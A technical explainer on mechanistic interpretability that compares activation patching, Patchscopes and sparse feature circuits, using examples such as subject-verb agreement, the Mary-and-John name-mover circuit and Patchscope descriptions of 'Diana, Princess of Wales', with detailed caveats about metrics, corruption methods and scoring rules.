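# Choosing between activation patching, Patchscopes and sparse feature circuits

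## What does each method try to find out?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Anyone with access to a language model's weights can record every number the model computes to predict the next word, but those numbers come without labels for what they represent.

Activation patching copies some of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Patchscopes, which a team at Google and Tel Aviv University introduced in 2024, copy activations into a separate prompt worded to get a model to describe what they represent. Sparse feature circuits, also from 2024, split activations into features, smaller pieces that a person may be able to name, and trace how those features lead to a behaviour.

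### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (six in Pythia-70M, a small research model mentioned often below). After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

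The thing that travels up the stack is the residual stream: a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A standard layer adds to it twice, once through its attention module and once through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

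h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as the layer receives it. Each step is an addition, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have written so far. That is what makes it sensible to ask what one part of the model contributed. (Pythia models deviate slightly: both halves of a layer read the same incoming h, so attention cannot affect the MLP beside it.)

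Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one. It turns the resulting match scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and writes the result into the stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result to the original width. The entries of the wide middle vector are the MLP's neurons.

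An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. A component is a built-in part of the model, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or the residual stream at one layer.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Individual neurons seem like the natural thing to study, and studying them occasionally works. For example, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports a neuron in Google's Gemma 2B that, at least in the sentences tested, promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

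More often, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several things with no evident connection. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the paper that introduced the method, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) show a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and even more strongly to capital letters and numbers. They were studying a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses, and could not work out whether this neuron would push it towards "professor" or "nurse".

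The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties than its vectors have entries. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. With hundreds of dimensions, the overlap is smaller because a great many directions can be nearly at right angles, but each neuron's axis still overlaps with several of them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, partly because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each property its own.

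Even if the superposition hypothesis is wrong, there is a case for looking past neurons if some other unit is easier to interpret. The usual candidate is the feature, a direction in activation space (a fixed mixture of the vector's entries) that is meant to stand for one interpretable property. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable various units were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8, a large gap, though features were still far from fully interpretable. The raters came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so the general public might give different scores.

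The words "meant to" in that definition matter. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of its concept and to causally affect what the model does, and a direction that looks meaningful can fail the second test. There is also evidence that some concepts don't lie along a single direction.

A feature on its own explains little about a model's behaviour, so researchers look for a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show information flowing between them. In a well-known example, two attention heads together predict that C comes next in the sequence A B C A B, which neither could do alone. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C now encodes that it follows B. The second head, at the final B, attends to the position with that information and raises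 the score of C. A sparse feature circuit is the same general kind of graph, but instead of whole attention heads, its nodes are SAE features and error terms for whatever the SAE failed to capture.

### One sentence, three questions

Marks and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like ..." as an example. The next word could be "does" but not "do", because the subject, "athlete", is singular. The plural "managers" is closer to the verb, which makes "do" an easy mistake. A model that gets this right must have encoded that the subject is singular and made that information available four words later.

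(The final "like" matters. Without it, the next verb belongs to the managers, and the model faces a different task. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, whose data Marks and colleagues adapted, observed two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence.)

Researchers use **activation patching on components** to find where the model carries the subject's number. A researcher runs the model on the sentence and on its plural version, "The athletes that the managers like ...", and stores the activations. In a third pass, described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the researcher runs the plural sentence again but overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the singular run. If the model's preference shifts from "do" towards "does", the overwritten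 activation carried information that matters for the verb.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà did this in Gemma 2B with similar sentences, which also have a relative clause between subject and verb. In the early layers, the position that mattered was the subject noun. At layer 13, attention moved the noun's grammatical number to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same shift from the subject to the final token for information about which noun is the subject.

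In such an experiment, the researcher doesn't read the activation itself, but infers that it concerns grammatical number because that is the only difference between the two prompts. A successful swap also doesn't explain what the component was doing. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads for verb agreement across 29 languages. They state that patching identifies which heads matter but not how those heads behave, so they had to examine separately which words the heads attended to.

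Researchers use a **Patchscope** to find out what information about the subject can be read from an activation. The researcher takes the activation at "athlete" and inserts it into an unrelated prompt in place of a stand-in word. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) suggests prompts such as "Tell me facts about X". The model then continues the prompt, and might write that X is a person, plays a sport, or is one individual rather than several. The researcher needs no twin sentence and doesn't have to think of grammatical number beforehand.

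The athlete is only an illustration; the paper's own attribute experiments tested facts such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. If the model did write that X is a single person, that would be evidence that a model can recover the subject's grammatical number from the activation. It would not show whether the model used that information to choose "does" in the original run, which is what component patching tests.

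The position also matters because, in a model of this kind, the activation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The activation at "athlete" therefore cannot contain anything about the managers, who are mentioned later. To find out what the model represents about the subject when it predicts the verb, a researcher would inspect the activation at "like", preferably in a layer after the information has reached that position.

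**A sparse feature circuit** is meant to show which properties the model combines to pick the verb. It is a graph of features, each of which a person can try to label. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found features that detect the number of the subject, features that mark the start of the relative clause, and features that promote singular or plural verbs. Unlike a location such as "layer 13, last position", the graph suggests why the information has to move (a clause separates the subject from the verb) and which properties are involved, though only as accurately as the labels describe the features.

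### All three involve patching

Patchscopes is, in a sense, a variety of activation patching. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that patching is not new, and claim as their own contribution its use for decoding content in a flexible way. They call it "myopic" to use patching only for finding where information sits. Their formal definition is broad enough to include some older methods, such as causal tracing, which restores activations in a run with a noisy prompt to see which ones matter. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing methods: a Patchscope inserts an activation into a separate prompt to get a description of it.

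Feature circuits also use patching, but indirectly. They estimate how much the output would change if a single feature took its value from the twin sentence. There are far too many features to swap one at a time, so the method uses gradients to approximate the effects of many swaps at once.

The methods differ in their purpose and unit of analysis, not in whether they use patching. A researcher can patch to measure an effect or to decode content, and the unit can be a whole activation or a feature.

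| Method | Question about the athlete sentence | Purpose | Unit | Use of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching on components | Where does the model carry the subject's number? | Measure an effect | Whole activation | Swaps between twin prompts |
| Patchscope | What does this activation say about the subject? | Decode content | Whole activation | Swaps into a separate prompt |
| Sparse feature circuit | Which properties combine to pick the verb? | Measure effects | Feature | Estimates many swaps from gradients |

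By purpose, the odd one out is the Patchscope; by unit, it is the feature circuit. Activation patching shares something with each of them.

### Top-down and bottom-up

People often divide these approaches into "top-down" and "bottom-up" interpretability. A top-down method examines a whole activation to determine what it represents. A bottom-up method explains the model's behaviour in terms of small units and the connections between them.

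*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into bottom-up and top-down methods. The bottom-up category includes sparse autoencoders and the search for circuits in general. The top-down category is representation engineering, which looks for high-level concepts in the overall pattern of a model's activations and steers the model by changing that pattern. Patchscopes are a different technique, but the top-down label fits them well enough because they also treat the activation as a whole.

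Labels such as "bottom-up" are fine as a first orientation, but they also mislead. A feature circuit starts with a chosen behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the model's preference for "do" over "does". The graph leaves out features that don't affect that number. "Bottom-up" wrongly suggests that a researcher gathers small parts and sees what they add up to.

With sparse feature circuits, the researcher doesn't have to choose the explanation in advance, which leaves room for discovery. Marks and colleagues even used an algorithm to choose the behaviours, by grouping passages that the model seemed to process alike. In one group, the next word was always "to". The circuit revealed two separate mechanisms behind what looked like a single behaviour, one for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to".

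A Patchscope intervenes on the model's processing, although "top-down" makes it sound like passive reading. The original run, on the athlete sentence, is unchanged, but the researcher overwrites an activation in the run on the second prompt. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on the inserted activation, the wording of the new prompt and the remaining layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say of their own method, "we intervene on the generation process". Barez and colleagues add to the impression of passive reading when they introduce the whole family of methods that put activations into words as working "without intervening on or decomposing the underlying activation". They are right about decomposing, and their claim about intervening is compatible with Ghandeharioun and colleagues' description if it refers only to the original run.

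Activation patching on components fits neither label well. It treats each activation as a whole, as a Patchscope does, but researchers use it to assemble circuits one attention head at a time, which is bottom-up work.

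## What does activation patching on whole components show?

In the athlete example, the singular sentence is the clean prompt, and the researcher wants to explain the model's behaviour on it. The plural version is the corrupted prompt. The experiment also needs a metric for the behaviour. A suitable one is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for "does" minus its logit for "do". Logits are the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities.

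The researcher measures this metric in three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls clean, corrupted and patched. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. The model then recomputes everything that depends on that activation.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The indirect effect is the change that the replacement causes. If m is the metric, x the prompt in use, a the component's activation and a′ its replacement, then:

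indirect effect = m(x with a replaced by a′) − m(x) = 2 − (−1) = 3

Activation patching measures the indirect effect exactly, because the researcher replaces the component's activation and runs the rest of the model. Attribution patching, which feature circuits rely on, only estimates it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the "total effect" and reserves "indirect effect" for the part that reaches the output through other components.

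An effect of 3 is hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

The patch scored 0.75, meaning that it closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean results. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Scores are sometimes negative, which means that the clean activation pushed the model further towards the wrong answer. Scores for different components need not add up to 1, and several successive layers can each score close to 1 because the same information passes through all of them. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the component is responsible for 75% of the result.

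### What the two prompts leave out

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps find where the model processes the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt helps find where it stores the language. Neither patch will reveal a component that registers "the answer is a place", since that is true of all three prompts.

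The way a researcher corrupts the prompt can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda tried replacing the key words with similar ones, such as another landmark. They also tried adding random (Gaussian) noise to the vectors for those words, as earlier work on factual recall had done. They tested both methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with word replacement.

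To find out why, they used a task that researchers already understood well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit's "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, while its "S-inhibition" heads reduce their attention to the repeated name, "John".

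On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Word replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names. With noise, the name movers split their attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads' values, recovery was 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement produced a sharper peak than noise did.

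The results even depended on which words were replaced. Patching missed most of the name movers when the second "John" was replaced, but almost every variant of the method found all three when "Mary" and the first "John" were replaced instead.

Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, and logit difference over probability as the metric. They argue against probability because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, which make the correct name less likely. In the corrupted run the correct name's probability was already about 0.03, so a patch could hardly lower it further, and the probability metric missed one of the two heads. Logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected both.

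These older tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters, short completion tasks, and patches only from the clean run to the corrupted one. They don't show how large the discrepancies would be in a current model, but they show that two reasonable set-ups can give different maps of the same behaviour. A patching result therefore means little without its prompts and metric.

Logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, because the model favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run. A patch that merely damages the model, so that it prefers neither answer, will therefore look like an improvement. In the example above, moving from −1 to 0 would count as a recovery of 0.25, although the patch had restored no information about the athlete. They advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

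### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure so far, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite answers.

Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which determines the output. In the clean run A and B both carry the right signal, and in the corrupted run neither does. C might need both signals (an AND) or just one (an OR).

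| Patch | C needs A and B | C needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: clean A into the corrupted run | No change, because B is still wrong | Behaviour returns |
| Noising: corrupted A into the clean run | Behaviour breaks | No change, because B is still right |

A is part of the mechanism in both cases, but a researcher who used only denoising would dismiss it in the AND case, and one who used only noising would dismiss it in the OR case.

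Successful denoising supports the claim that an activation is sufficient, meaning that restoring it brings the behaviour back when everything else stays as it was in the corrupted run. Successful noising supports the claim that the activation is necessary, meaning that the behaviour depends on it when everything else stays as it was in the clean run. Neither claim implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar result for patching a component versus removing it. In its model, the effect of a patch depends on how much the component's value differs between the two prompts, whereas the effect of removal depends on the value in the run itself. If several components each carry enough of the difference to change the answer, each is sufficient and none is necessary.

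A component can be sufficient to restore an output under denoising and still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising only the neuron restores "Prize", because the neuron's stored value already includes the head's effect from the clean run. Denoising by itself would therefore miss the head, even though the head was essential to producing that value.

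The same property can cause false positives. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts in which some examples contradict others. Some heads encode the conflict, and later parts of the model resolve it. Patching clean activations into the heads that encode the conflict removes it, so the model recovers and those heads appear to have resolved it. For this reason, the study measured each head's direct contribution to the output instead of patching.

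A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives three reasons why restoring an activation might do nothing even though the component matters: the clean value may not fit the corrupted context, there may be several redundant circuits, or the information may be spread over more than one activation.

### From a search to a test

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory work, a researcher patches components one at a time across the whole model to see which ones affect the output. They recommend starting with coarse components, such as the residual stream at each layer, before patching individual heads. The prompts should differ in one narrow respect, and the metric should be continuous, because many components make small contributions that a right-or-wrong score would miss.

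Exploratory work produces a hypothesis about which components form the circuit. To confirm it, the researcher noises everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checks whether the behaviour survives. The prompts for this test should be more varied and change every property that the circuit supposedly handles. Accuracy is an acceptable metric at this stage because the test is whether the model still answers correctly. A circuit that passes isn't necessarily the smallest that would pass, and other discovery methods may produce a different circuit.

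A sweep over single components also doesn't show how they are connected. If patching head A changes the output, A may affect it directly or through a later head B. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases because the change spreads to all later components. **Path patching** restricts the change to a chosen route.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the Mary-and-John circuit, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's contribution at a time with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the output through residual connections and MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Replacing the contributions of three heads, the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure one step back, tracing paths to the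 name movers' query vectors instead of the output, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

Path patching is slower than a single sweep, but it found heads that a sweep can miss. Zhang and Nanda's single-head experiments missed most of the name movers, and they concluded that a full account of this circuit needs both path patching and extensive manual inspection. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also from 2023, developed the technique into a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behavior is located.

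### Components that cover for each other

Wang and colleagues also found "backup name mover" heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. These heads do little in normal operation but copy the name to the output when the main name movers are disabled. Neither noising nor path patching fully solves this complication.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how much this can hide. They removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the model's margin in favour of the correct name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. On that evidence, the heads that write the answer hardly matter. But when Gong and colleagues removed the eight known backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. (They removed heads outright instead of swapping activations between paired prompts, but noising runs into the same problem whenever a backup can still read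 the clean information.)

McGrath and colleagues also found this in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, while studying factual recall. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the redundancy.

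Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% from the work on the Hydra effect, which would leave the original component visible, but at less than a third of its real importance. They suggest thinking of backups as an OR, which is a reason to try denoising as well as noising. The analogy is imperfect because both inputs to an OR are active in the clean run, whereas a backup head is mostly idle, so copying its clean activation into the corrupted run should restore very little.

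Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if a researcher examines components one at a time in the intact model. They instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at ranking the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

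### Patching a conditional rule

Careful prompt design can make activation patching more informative. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (August 2026) gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. A model that follows the rule has to determine whether the condition is true and then choose the corresponding word. These two steps are hard to separate with only two prompts, because changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both the truth of the condition and the correct answer.

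Thavarasa and Sukumar used several source prompts, called donors. Two of them swap the answers in the rule ("output cat, otherwise dog"). The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from each donor into a base run where the condition was true and the answer was "dog".

| Donor | Condition | Donor's own answer | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if the layer carries the answer |
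|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different number | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, same number | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, different number | False | dog | cat | dog |

The swapped-rule donors show whether a patch transfers the condition or the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight Google model, the effect of patches at layers 20 to 22 depended on the donor's condition. The donor with a true condition never changed the base answer, even though its own answer was "cat", while the donor with a false condition changed it in 97% to 100% of cases. At layer 23, the effect depended on the donor's own answer instead. The donor that answered "cat" produced "cat" 99% of the time, and the donor that answered "dog" never did.

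The study repeated this in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B and in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, a middle layer met criteria that Thavarasa and Sukumar had set in advance. The exception, Qwen in Tamil, scored 0.57, below the 0.6 cutoff. They attribute this to their selection rule picking a slightly late layer, which is plausible because an earlier layer passes.

They also used a **label-mass gate** to guard against patches that merely damage the model. The gate adds up the probabilities of the two permitted answers after each patch. If the total is below 0.30, the patch doesn't count as changing the answer, even if "cat" is now more likely than "dog". With the gate in place, random vectors of the same size as real activations changed the answer in only about 2% of cases. The gate is lenient, since a patch can pass with up to 70% of the probability on other words, but it excludes the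 worst cases.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses different controls for the same purpose. It compares each patch with one to the same heads from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens, and with one to an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. It credits the circuit only if the real patch beats both.

### Location without a description

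Thavarasa and Sukumar found that replacing the activation at a particular layer changes the answer, and that the change follows the truth of the condition. This is a causal result, which they could not have obtained by only observing the activations. They limit their claims to location and separability and don't claim to have found the complete mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as their example. They argue that an intervention supports the claim that changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions, but doesn't show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

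*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run, but the weights that produce it may be elsewhere. In Gemma-3-4B, patching at the number's position had the strongest effect at layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20. The model apparently evaluates the condition there, then moves the result to the last token.

Whether the middle layers hold a truth value is harder to settle, because they might instead hold the number, which later layers then compare to 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar argue against this, partly because patching along a single direction that they had trained to capture truth recovered 0.67 of the difference, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. But they concede that a patch between rules with different thresholds, which they did not run, would decide the matter. For instance, they could take the activation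 for the number 6 under the rule "greater than 7", where the condition is false, and insert it into a run with the rule "greater than 5". The model should then answer "cat" if the activation holds a truth value and "dog" if it holds the number 6.

With enough contrasts of this kind, a researcher can rule out interpretations of an activation one by one. But the researcher has to think of each interpretation first, because the experiment only measures how the output changes.

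## How does a Patchscope turn an activation into words?

A Patchscope shifts some of that work to a model. The researcher chooses a question about an activation, and the model generates the answer.

### Source and target

Ghandeharioun and colleagues define a Patchscope by nine settings. Four, (S, i, M, ℓ), specify the source, the activation the researcher wants to read. The other five, (T, i∗, f, M∗, ℓ∗), specify the target, where the activation goes. In one example, they examine how Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales".

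| Setting | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Source prompt | "Diana, Princess of Wales" |
| i | Position in the source prompt | The last token of "Wales" |
| M | Source model | Vicuna 13B |
| ℓ | Source layer | Each early layer in turn |
| T | Target prompt | Three names with descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", then "x" |
| i∗ | Position in the target prompt | "x" |
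| f | Mapping applied to the activation | None |
| M∗ | Target model | Vicuna 13B |
| ℓ∗ | Target layer | Same as the source layer |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the source model on the source prompt and store the activation at position i and layer ℓ.
2. Apply the mapping f, if there is one.
3. Run the target model on the target prompt as far as layer ℓ∗.
4. Overwrite the activation at position i∗ with the stored one, run the remaining layers, and let the model generate text.

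The three sample entries set up a pattern in which a description follows each name. If the last entry were an ordinary name, the model would describe it. Here a vector from another run stands in that position, and Vicuna wrote:

| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
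| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles", and more |

At first the activation seems to represent only Wales. Over the next few layers, attention adds information from the earlier words, starting with the nearest, until the activation represents a particular person.

These readings are specific to a layer because the target run does not include the source prompt. When the activation from layer 2 goes into layer 2 of the target run, 38 more layers process it. In the original run, some of those layers would have collected information from "Diana" and "Princess". The target prompt doesn't contain those words, so attention can only reach Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung. Anything in the description that comes from the source prompt must have passed through that one vector.

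The later layers can still add facts the model learned in training. The source prompt doesn't mention 1961 or Prince Charles. Perhaps the first six layers had already written those facts into the activation, or perhaps the activation only identified Diana and the other 34 layers supplied the rest. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a successful Patchscope shows only that information can be decoded with the help of the computation after the patch, not that the activation itself stores all of it. A description also doesn't show whether the model used the information in the original run.

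The intermediate descriptions are also easy to overinterpret. With "Will Smith" as the source prompt, Vicuna described the Smithsonian museums at layer 1 and the actor at layer 3, while Pythia 12B began with the gun manufacturer Smith & Wesson. Vicuna's text about the museums started with "sonian", so it was apparently completing "Smith" into a name that would suit the list. The activation at layer 1 may have represented little more than the word "Smith", so the description isn't good evidence that Vicuna briefly took Will Smith for a museum.

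### Older methods as special cases

Among the older methods that fit this definition is the **logit lens**, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally converts only its last-layer activations into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U h)

Here h is the activation, W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. In Patchscope terms, the target layer is the last one, and no attention remains after it, so the wording of the target prompt doesn't affect the result.

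In one example, GPT-2 had to complete the last word of "We train GPT-3, an aut". The logit lens showed "oreceptor" as its top guess in the earlier layers and "oregressive", the correct ending, in later ones. According to nostalgebraist, the method works partly because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of rewriting it, which encourages all layers to represent things in similar ways. But the output from very early layers is sometimes nonsense, and nostalgebraist warns that activations probably contain information that doesn't show up as scores over tokens.

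The tuned lens, a later refinement, replaces h with Ah + b. The matrix A and vector b come from a regression that predicts last-layer activations from activations at h's layer. This corrects for some of the differences between layers but requires training data.

Causal tracing uses the source prompt with noise added as its target prompt, and puts the activation back at the layer it came from. The later layers can still use information from the other words in the prompt, so a correct answer may not depend on the restored activation alone. That doesn't matter for measuring an effect, but it would make the output a poor description of the activation.

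### Next tokens and attributes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how early in a model's layers its next-token prediction can be recovered. They used a word-repetition prompt such as `cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?`, inserted an activation at the question mark, and compared the most likely next token with the one from the original run. On 2,000 text samples and four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this Patchscope outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

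The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Patchscope runs the layers between the activation and the output, while the two lenses skip them. If the Patchscope recovers the right token from layer 15, the remaining layers were able to finish the prediction without the original context, so the prediction may not have been complete at layer 15.

The second test was extracting attributes, such as a country's currency, from activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict an attribute. A Patchscope needs no labels. To look for a country's largest city, the researcher inserts the country's activation at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x" and checks whether the answer appears in the next 20 tokens.

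Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two on 12 tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They kept only facts that GPT-J could already state in response to an ordinary prompt, so these figures measure how often known facts could be recovered. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six tasks, significantly less accurate on one, and similar on the other five. Some of the results, averaged over source layers, were:

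| Attribute | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Broader category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The probe could hardly have done well on the chief executive task, because it could only choose among names in its training data and most companies have a chief executive whom no other company shares. Its score of 5.0% is therefore little evidence about whether the information was in the activation. The result does show a practical advantage of Patchscopes, which can produce any answer that the model can write. On seven other tasks, the probe got nothing right because it had too few examples, and the paper left those tasks out of its main comparison.

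The Patchscope beat the probe most clearly in early layers and lost to it mostly in late ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late activations encode more about the next token than about the subject's attributes. The attribute may still be there, but in a form harder for the model to recover outside its original context.

### One success at any layer

The scoring rule also favored the Patchscope. For each source activation, the researchers tried every target layer and counted the Patchscope as correct if any of the resulting texts contained the answer, whereas the probe made only one prediction.

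A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a text contained the right word by luck 5% of the time. In a model with 32 layers, if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one lucky success would be:

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

Neighbouring target layers tend to produce similar texts, so the real figure would be lower. The rule is also less of a problem for a chief executive's name than for an attribute with only a few common values, because a model is unlikely to produce the name by accident.

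In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated six of the attribute tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, mainly to test whether a model could do as well from the input text alone. Accuracy averaged 0.38 when success at any target layer counted, but about 0.1 with a single source layer (15) and a single target layer (the first). Accuracy at naming an athlete's sport fell from 0.73 to about 0.2. The two set-ups used different source layers, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues suspect that repeated attempts produce lucky successes for attributes with few likely answers, such as favourite sports and board games.

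They also found that average accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors. No step of the method depends on the order of the tests, so the cause may be in the software. Whatever the cause, researchers should be wary of small differences between Patchscope scores.

The any-layer rule is defensible for testing whether an attribute can be decoded at all. It poorly predicts what will happen when a researcher tries one configuration on an activation whose content is unknown. The researcher then has no known answer to use in deciding which of 32 texts to believe.

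### Descriptions, larger models and two-step questions

To see whether the pattern in the Diana example was typical, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from a question-answering dataset. They generated descriptions of each entity from the first 10 layers and measured word overlap with short Wikipedia descriptions. The overlap increased over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was much lower for the least popular entities, as one would expect if the model had seen little about them in training. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct description in different words scores badly.

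A Patchscope can also use a larger model to describe a smaller model's activations. The mapping f helps here because the two models may have vectors of different lengths and represent the same thing differently. Inserting activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally gave better descriptions than inserting them back into Vicuna 7B. This didn't hold for Pythia, where the 12-billion-parameter model wrote worse descriptions than the 6.9-billion-parameter one to begin with. Even a better description may not reflect what the smaller model knows, because the larger one may have added facts that the smaller one never learned.

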